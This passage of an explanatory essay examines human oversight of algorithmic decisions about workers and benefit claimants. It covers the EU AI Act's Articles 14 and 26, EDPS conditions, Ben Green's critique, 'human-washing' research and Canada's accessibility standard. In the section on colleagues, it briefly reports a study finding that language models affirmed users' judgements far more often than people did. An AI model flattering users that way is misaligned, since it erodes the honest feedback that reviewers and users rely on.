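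Petra would have failed under SB 7 because she gathered no evidence of her own. A duty to gather separate evidence is easier to check than a duty to make the review "meaningful", since an inspector can ask to see what the reviewer collected. It also gives the reviewer information that the software may lack, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County had. But an employer can gather papers to support a dismissal it has already decided on, so the papers alone do not prove that anyone weighed the evidence.

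### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight largely as a matter of product design. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists among these systems tools for recruiting and managing workers, and some that control access to essential public services. The rules would probably cover both Daniel's employer and Ruth's office.

The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires designers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things:

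- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Petra's 30-second review does not in itself break this rule. Article 14 concerns what the system enables her to do, so a screen with a clear explanation, a warning about automation bias and a working "reject" button could satisfy much of it even if she ignored all three. The duty to make her aware of the bias is also weak protection, because it doesn't give her more time to open Daniel's file.

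The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This gives Daniel a better argument. If Petra receives 60 recommendations a week and a proper review takes 40 minutes, she needs 40 hours a week to review them all. An employer that gave her two hours would struggle to show that it had supported her, although the Act does not say how much time is enough.

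The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where European or national law may treat the second check as disproportionate. A mistaken match in these settings can lead to someone being detained.

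### When the AI Act applies

The high-risk rules do not yet bind Daniel's employer. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as certain machines, the date is 2 August 2028. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period, so the rules may not cover an older tool until later.

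The EU attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, shows that by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Companies therefore still lack an official standard for effective oversight in practice.

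The July amendments also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who deal with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Union said the change would ease the burden on smaller companies. Article 26 separately requires competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems, but until it applies, Petra's employer can meet the general duty with fairly modest training.

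### The European Data Protection Supervisor's conditions

The EDPS sets out four conditions for effective oversight, taken from Sterz and colleagues. These conditions are guidance and do not interpret any law. The details about Petra below are invented to show how a review can meet one condition and fail the others.

| Condition | Petra's situation |
|---|---|
| The system gives her a means to intervene | The "reject" button works |
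| She has the information she needs | The doctor's note is in another system |
| She has agency, meaning real freedom to override | She must defend every rejection to a regional director |
| Her intentions suit the role | Her bonus depends on boxes packed per hour |

Petra is not solely responsible for solving any of the problems in the last three rows. The EDPS therefore addresses much of its advice to organisations, which should provide enough time, suitable training, decent working conditions and protection from reprisals for overriding the system.

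A reviewer's intentions are the hardest condition to write into law. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants who received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias were no more likely to follow them than those who received recommendations from an AI that was not, and participants often put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with time, information and authority might therefore use them to do what the employer wants.

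The EDPS also suggests ways to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport scanners can insert a realistic image of a weapon into a real bag's X-ray, then show the screener whether they spotted it. A benefits office could similarly add 20 old files with known errors to Ruth's queue. If she accepted the wrong advice on 15 of them, the office would have evidence that its review was failing, which it could not get from a record of her clicks on ordinary files.

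Another option is to have two people review the same case. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, she can check the reasoning but may anchor on the decision. If they work separately, their disagreement is more informative, but the office pays for two full reviews. Reviewing only a sample of cases is cheaper, but it may find mistakes only after they have harmed people, and it doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled.

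### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. He argues that most of them depend on oversight that people cannot reliably provide. Reviewers miss errors, as earlier experiments on over-reliance found, and they also override good advice. Yet the policies allow an agency to use a risky algorithm if someone oversees it. The oversight then makes a faulty system look acceptable without making it safe, and the agency can blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

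The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and sometimes suggested unsafe or incorrect ones. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the software confidently. Watson was a commercial product used by specialists, so the problem extends beyond government offices and junior staff.

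Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it was appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight worked. The public could then review and approve the plan. Before scoring any real applicants, Ruth's office would have to test how often caseworkers caught wrong flags.

Defenders of oversight rules can answer that badly organised reviews should be improved. Staff in Allegheny County did reduce some of their tool's disparities, so people can sometimes correct for a score's faults. According to the European Commission's text of the AI Act, oversight is meant to deal particularly with risks that persist after the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data quality, have been applied. An agency that met all these requirements would not be using human review to excuse an untested model.

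Johann Laux's more ambitious proposal assumes that reviewers are fallible. The EDPS describes it as "institutionalised distrust", and it borrows from the way democracies limit officials they do not fully trust. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate its supervisors, involve several people in oversight and publish tests of how well the system works. Those affected could go to court.

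This reply is consistent with much of Green's case, since both proposals require a justification and evidence. They differ on what should happen when the evidence is missing. Green's rule would stop the agency from starting, while Article 14 lets an organisation go ahead without publishing any measurement of how many errors its reviewers catch. Green's approach is safer if the existing process is tolerable. If that process is slow or biased, as Amsterdam's was, waiting for proof also leaves people exposed to avoidable mistakes.

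### The people around the system

Most oversight rules concern one person and one machine. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends at least as much on relations among people. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction with others. On this view, Petra cannot just learn oversight on a training course and then apply it alone at her desk.

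Relations with colleagues come first in the proposal. A confident score may discourage a professional from asking someone else, and a chatbot may make criticism from colleagues less welcome. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did. Participants preferred and trusted the models that agreed with them. Daniel's shift supervisor knew about the lighter duties, so talking to the supervisor for two minutes would have helped Petra more than looking at the screen for longer.

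Professionals also need to work with developers. The professionals can help choose and repair data, monitor the model and explain what its outputs mean in practice, while the developers learn how people use it. If Ruth could report the late payroll records to someone able to add the missing field, her discovery would help every later applicant, whereas an override helps only the person whose file is open.

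The third relationship is between professionals and the people their decisions affect. Petra could have asked Daniel why his output had dropped before she confirmed the dismissal. None of this requires better software, but it takes time, and no experiment supports the proposal. Personal relations can also make treatment less equal, as when Ruth overrode a correct flag for a house painter she liked. A law could require Petra to consult somebody and record the answer, but it could hardly require a workplace where people speak frankly.

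### A brief review can make a decision seem fair

Public opinion may not push organisations towards better oversight. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Participants considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer gave the case minimal scrutiny.

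Adding a human reviewer eliminated the preference for human judges over algorithms among White participants and conservatives, but only reduced it among Black liberals. An earlier version of the research, summarised by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), covered more than 4,800 observations and reported that, before a reviewer was added, this preference was weaker among Black participants than among White ones. Less confidence in human judges could help explain both findings, but that is conjecture.

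*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier study by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, linked the perceived advantage of human judges mainly to beliefs that they were more accurate and thorough. This makes the later result more puzzling, because if people care about thoroughness, a cursory review should reassure them less than a careful one. Perhaps they assume that even a brief look by a judge catches serious mistakes.

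Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that token oversight will make a flawed process seem legitimate. The experiments measured opinions about court cases and did not test whether the decisions were right. People who had just lost their own jobs might also judge a 30-second review more harshly than onlookers would. Still, an organisation, or a government deciding what the law should require, could rely on surveys of perceived fairness and conclude that Petra's review was good enough.

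### Canada's standard and who wrote it

Accessibility Standards Canada, a government body that develops standards to remove barriers for disabled people, published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025) in 2025. A committee of 17 experts wrote the standard. Its chair was Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. The other members came from universities, disability organisations, government and companies such as Adobe.

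The publisher requires at least 30 per cent of the technical experts on its committees to be people with disabilities and lived experience, and 30 per cent to come from groups such as women, Indigenous peoples and visible minorities. It also pays disabled people for taking part. They could therefore influence the rules as they were being written, whereas people in most of the projects described earlier could only comment on systems that others had planned.

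The standard is voluntary. An organisation must meet the requirements worded with "shall" to claim compliance, but Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce them.

### Participation and fair treatment

Organisations following the standard must seek disabled people's input from when they first consider an AI system through its design, purchase and use. They must pay disabled people or their organisations to test accessibility before launch. In Amsterdam, by contrast, officials consulted the Participation Council after work on Smart Check had begun.

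Parts of the standard go beyond consultation. Disabled people must be "active participants in the decisions" when an organisation assesses a system's risks, and national disability organisations must help set the thresholds for unacceptable harm. But the standard does not give them a veto, so an organisation could involve them at every stage, disagree with their advice and still build the system if it met the other requirements.

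On fair treatment, the standard requires organisations to make AI comparably accurate, reliable and robust for disabled people and others. Organisations must report results for disabled people separately, which would reveal the kind of gap that a 94.6 per cent average can hide. They must also keep a public register of harms and contested decisions, and halt any system that no longer meets the criteria for accessibility or fair treatment.

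The standard does not define how close results must be to count as "comparable". A difference of two percentage points might be trivial in a film recommender but serious in a benefits office. The committee avoided precise technical limits because disabled people's needs vary widely and AI changes quickly. This keeps the standard adaptable, but it also lets an organisation choose a lenient measure and call the results comparable.

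### The choice not to use AI

The most distinctive part of the standard addresses what its committee calls statistical discrimination. Even if the training data include disabled people in proportion to their numbers, many will still differ from most people in the data. The standard therefore requires organisations to get disabled people's informed consent, and give them access to an equivalent alternative, before subjecting them to AI-assisted decisions.

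The standard also lets clients, employees and other affected people request a decision made without AI, or one made with AI under direct human oversight and verification. The alternative must be just as timely and complete. Daniel could have asked for a decision without the software however long Petra planned to spend on the recommendation. Under Article 22, by contrast, a meaningful review would have ended his right to avoid automated decisions.

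A later clause is less clear. It requires the alternatives to include a human decision *or* human supervision by somebody with expertise in disabled people's needs. An organisation could read this as permission to offer only supervised AI, although the earlier clause lets the individual choose.

Letting people decline a model helps them only if the alternative is good. In Amsterdam, applicants who declined the model would have gone back to caseworkers, who had biases of their own. The standard partly deals with this by requiring organisations to keep staff who can make fair decisions about disabled people. People who opt out may also leave the model with fewer examples of unusual cases, making it worse for those who stay. An organisation could reduce that problem by testing the model on old files from people who consent.

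### Human oversight in the Canadian standard

The standard gives little guidance on how a reviewer should examine an AI's recommendation. An organisation must plan where human control enters the process and explain how people can obtain a human alternative. It must also have a traceable chain of responsibility showing who is accountable for accessible and fair decisions. Petra's name on a dismissal would be part of that chain, but it would not make her review adequate.

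It requires the tools for monitoring and assessing AI to be accessible to disabled staff. A blind caseworker would have grounds to ask for payroll records that his screen reader can read. Such access could improve oversight more than a general instruction to be vigilant.

### Who must be included and who can enforce it

The European and British laws require less participation than the Canadian standard but have regulators behind them.

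| Rule | Whom organisations must include | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and its British version | Affected people or their representatives, "where appropriate", when assessing high-risk uses of data | Data-protection regulators and courts |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system | National authorities, to which anyone can complain |
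| Canadian standard | Disabled people, at every stage | Nobody, unless a law or contract makes it binding |

The phrase "where appropriate" gives organisations considerable room not to ask anyone. The AI Act requires organisations to inform workers before the system is in use, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in its guide for organisations that use AI, but this duty gives workers no vote on the system. Daniel might learn that software would monitor his packing rate but have no chance to say that it should account for lighter duties.

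The Canadian standard's participation rules cover only people with disabilities. Daniel might qualify because of his injury, since Canadian law counts temporary impairments that interact with barriers as disabilities. Marta's two employers and irregular hours would not be enough to qualify her, but she could still use the standard's option to have a decision made without AI.

Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend its standards to the minister responsible for accessibility, and the government could make this one mandatory through regulations. A public agency could also write it into a contract with a software supplier. But the supplier would normally owe its duties to the agency, so an applicant harmed by a breach would have to persuade the agency to act.
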